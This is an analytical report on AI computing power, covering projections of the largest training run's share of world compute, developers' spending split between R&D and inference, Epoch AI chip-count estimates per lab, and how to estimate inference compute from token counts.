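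| Growth of training compute | Growth of the stock | Share grows per year | Reaches 10% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 2.5x | 2.4x | 2029 | 2032 |
| 5x | 2.5x | 2.0x | 2030 | 2033 |
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.6x | 2032 | 2037 |
| 5x | 3.3x | 1.5x | 2033 | 2039 |
| 3.3x (runs stop getting longer) | 2.5x | 1.3x | 2037 | 2046 |

Training compute can't grow 5x a year forever while the stock grows 2.5x, but these dates are too far apart to be very useful as a forecast. The starting share matters less than the growth rates. Starting at 0.13% instead of 0.45% delays the date in the second row by less than two years.

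Run length would probably break the trend earlier than the second row suggests. If Grok 4 took three months to train and the largest clusters grow only as fast as the stock, as Epoch's breakdown implies, runs that lengthen by 1.53x a year would reach a full year in late 2028. By then the largest run would use about 1.3% of the world's annual computation, and its share would stop rising unless developers gave it a larger part of the stock.

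Carey's affordability test also gives earlier dates. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5x a year and estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million. On that trend, the largest run would reach Carey's limits of $20 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030, when it would still use only about a tenth of the world's chips. Companies now spend far more on AI than they did when Carey chose those limits, so a $20 billion run may now be affordable.

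### Why the record says little about total capacity

The size of the largest training run depends on how one developer uses a small part of the world's chips, so it can stall while the total stock of computing power grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of Nvidia computing power rose about fivefold between the end of 2018 and the end of 2020, from 2.6 × 10¹⁹ to 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but the largest training run less than doubled from 2018 to 2021. The largest run can also grow much faster than the stock, as it did before 2018, when developers were learning to use many chips at once.

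In 2018, OpenAI distinguished the compute used to train a single model from total compute. It chose to measure compute per model because it expected this figure to track how powerful the best models were, and noted that the figure "differs greatly from total bulk compute". Most neural-network computation at the time was already inference.

A training run sets a minimum on how much hardware exists. To train Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within a year at 40% utilization, xAI needed at least 40,000 H100s or their equivalent. This minimum doesn't depend on sales data, but it is far too low to test the sales-based estimate of 12 million H100e. Even if the true total were a tenth of that estimate, it would have been enough to train seven Grok 4s at once in three months.

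## Compute used by AI developers and for inference

A final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's own computing power. Before the run, the developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data with existing models and trains models that it never releases. Afterwards, it runs inference for as long as people use the model. The figure of 5x annual growth in training compute excludes this work. To account for it, researchers estimate a developer's total compute, mostly from its spending and its data centers' power capacity.

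### Where the money goes

Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 cloud bill using documents that the company had shared with investors and that journalists had seen. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) spending at about $5 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

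The final training runs of the models that OpenAI released cost only about $500 million, or 10% of R&D spending and 7% of the total bill. The cost of GPT-4.5 is especially uncertain. Epoch's low assumptions about its cluster, training time and rental price give a cost of $130 million, and its high ones give $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of R&D spending, so most of the money would still have gone elsewhere.

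Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that had published financial accounts before listing on the stock market. Final runs accounted for 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is uncertain, and falls to 12% without it.

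These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would differ. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs had twice the utilization of its other R&D work, the 10% of spending that went to final runs would have accounted for about 18% of the operations.

OpenAI's spending then shifted toward inference. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion, about half of it for R&D. R&D spending therefore grew about 1.6x in a year and inference spending about 4.5x. R&D spending rose even though GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so a forecaster who followed only the flagship models would have wrongly predicted a fall.

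The newest breakdown comes from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It is better evidence than leaked projections because a company is legally liable for what its prospectus tells investors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated the last row of costs by subtraction, using its own estimate for free users.

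| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3x |
| Serving free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4x |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9x |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14x |

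At least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and internal use, up from about 50% a year earlier. OpenAI's share fell in 2025. A forecaster therefore can't apply one developer's split to another, or even to the same developer a year later.

Revenue is an even worse guide to inference compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 14x while its spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3x. Cheaper serving explains some of the gap, but the company also says demand exceeded its available compute.

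The split between R&D and inference depends partly on accounting. When Anthropic's staff use Claude, the chips are doing inference, but the cost falls under R&D. Internal use of this kind may be growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

### From electricity to chips

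Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many H100e each of five leading developers has available, because dollars and FLOP are both awkward units for comparing them. Each total combines R&D and inference, and Epoch separates the two only for OpenAI.

| Developer | Main evidence for 2025 | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
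|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power capacity it disclosed | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and an estimated share | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | Power capacity estimated by OpenAI | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and an estimated share | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | Its own data centers | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

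The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed power capacities of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts for the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay. It then divides the power by what each chip needs, as it does for individual data centers. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, which gives 690 H100e per megawatt. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which gives 1,210 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would be 1.3 million H100e if it were all H100s and 2.4 million if it were all GB200s.

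Epoch also estimated OpenAI's computing power by dividing its cloud spending by rental prices. For the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the power-based estimate of 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, well above the power-based estimate of 384,000. The estimated growth in 2025 is therefore 4.5x based on power and 3.2x based on spending.

The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it is based on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and a competitor has reasons to distort that number. Anthropic's capacity in the memo is 74% of OpenAI's, but its cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Scaling by spending would give about 0.73 million H100e, which is below Epoch's interval. However, Amazon's data centers alone probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented chips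 from Google, so Epoch's higher estimate is more plausible. Anthropic's spending may have been low for its capacity because it added much of that capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip.

For Google DeepMind, Epoch multiplies three numbers:

4.98 million H100e owned by Google × 69% running × 46% used by DeepMind = 1.58 million H100e

Google has said that its cloud business used about half of its AI compute in 2025. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, and says these shares require "significant guesswork". Its estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because Meta doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

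Epoch also defines compute differently for different developers. It includes the chips that Amazon and Google use to run Anthropic's models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for those chips. It leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft because OpenAI didn't pay for them, although including them could increase OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. For every developer, Epoch counts the chips available, including idle ones.

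### Most AI compute is elsewhere

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the same five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. The later figures add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to come online, roughly 16 million H100e were running, and the five developers' share was 38%.

If chips take two quarters to start running, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about 5.7 million of them, or 47%. This estimate uses the low end of Epoch's range for the share of chips running at Google and at Meta, because a longer delay means that fewer of their chips were running too. Without that adjustment, the five developers' share would be 51%. The finding therefore still holds with a longer delay, but only narrowly.

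Data on developers' compute also depends on sales data. Epoch's figures for chips owned by Google and Meta come from its estimates of chip sales, as does the world total. If all of those estimates were 20% too high, correcting them would lower the world total and the figures for DeepMind and Meta, but would hardly change the other three. The combined share would rise from 38% to about 43%. Data on developers' compute is closer than chip sales to what AI forecasters want to know, but it can't serve as an independent check on the sales estimates.

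OpenAI's computing power seems to have grown faster than the industry's. It grew about 4x in 2025, according to Epoch's May estimate, while the world's stock tripled and new capacity grew 2.7x. But the estimate based on spending is 3.2x, barely above the growth of the world's stock, which makes the lead less certain. Epoch says there isn't enough evidence to draw stable trend lines.

If the leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world total, it can't do so indefinitely. Epoch gives the example of two developers that together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total. A forecast that applies growth in chip sales to the leading developers may therefore be too low for the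 next few years, and one that extends the developers' own growth will eventually be too high.

### Owners and users

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gives the share as about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The share is therefore uncertain by a few percentage points, but both estimates show a slight rise.

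The 71% can't be added to the developers' 38% because the two groups overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, mostly from these same companies, and DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to two of them.

Nobody has a full breakdown of the compute that the five developers don't use. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Google and Meta had about 2.7 million H100e running outside their AI labs, though Google rented some of that to Anthropic. They used much of the rest to recommend videos and posts, choose advertisements or serve cloud customers. Elsewhere, Epoch says the likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies running openly available models, and groups working on images, audio, biology and robotics.

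Compute can also move from one AI developer to another without anyone making or selling a chip. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. The deal would not change counts of chip sales or data centers, but it shifted the use of that compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic.

Compute rental deals make it harder to estimate compute from spending. According to Epoch AI, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, they equal about 280,000 H100e, and the price is $4.50 per H100e-hour. Long-term contracts in August 2025 cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. An estimate based on the payment and those older prices would be 790,000 to 970,000 H100e, about three times the 280,000 figure.

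Estimates of Anthropic's recent compute from its spending also depend on the assumed price. Epoch AI reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 2.3 million H100e for the quarter. At $4.50, it would rent 1.0 million, less than the company already had at the end of 2025, so Anthropic's average price was almost certainly lower than Google's. The AI Chip Users data has no estimate for late 2026 to check these figures against.

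### Counting tokens

A researcher can also estimate inference from its output, without knowing who owns the chips. At two operations per token for each active parameter (one that the model uses on that token),

Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

As an illustration, suppose that a company reports processing one quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens a month, and that its models have 100 billion active parameters:

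2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month

At that rate, the company would match the training compute of Grok 4 in two and a half months. Spread evenly over the month, the work would require about 38,000 H100s running at peak performance, or about 380,000 H100e at 10% utilization.

The multiplication is easy, but an outsider has to guess most of the inputs. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | H100e needed |
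|---|---|
| None | 380,000 |
| 10 billion active parameters | 38,000 |
| 400 billion active parameters | 1.5 million |
| 80% of tokens come from a cache | 77,000 |
| Every token follows 262,000 tokens of earlier text | 1.4 million |
| 40% utilization | 96,000 |
| 5% utilization | 770,000 |

Model size matters most, and one company's total can combine a large model for difficult tasks with a very small one for summaries.

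Token counts can overstate compute because of caching. An agent on a long task resends the earlier text to the model at every step. The company may count those tokens each time, even though the chips can reuse stored results and skip most of the arithmetic. The table assumes that cached tokens use no computing resources, which is a slight underestimate because they still take up memory.

Long contexts have the opposite effect. Relating tokens to each other adds about 8% to the work per token for the largest Llama 3.1 model at 8,192 tokens. This extra work grows in proportion to the length, so at 262,000 tokens the total work per token is about 3.7 times as large. Newer designs may avoid much of this increase. Epoch AI found that the delay before the first token grows with the square of the text length for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude 5. A correction for long contexts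 that fits one company's models could therefore be badly wrong for another's.

Combining the four ranges by the square root of the sum of squares, as in the earlier calculation of useful work, gives roughly 14,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a factor of about 110. Knowing the active parameters exactly would narrow the range to a factor of 19. A token count could therefore be useful evidence if the company also published each model's size and separated cached tokens from new ones.

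Growth in token counts is only slightly more reliable than the counts themselves as a measure of inference compute. If a company's token count grows 5x while the company moves half of its traffic to a model with a tenth of the active parameters, its inference compute grows about 2.8x.
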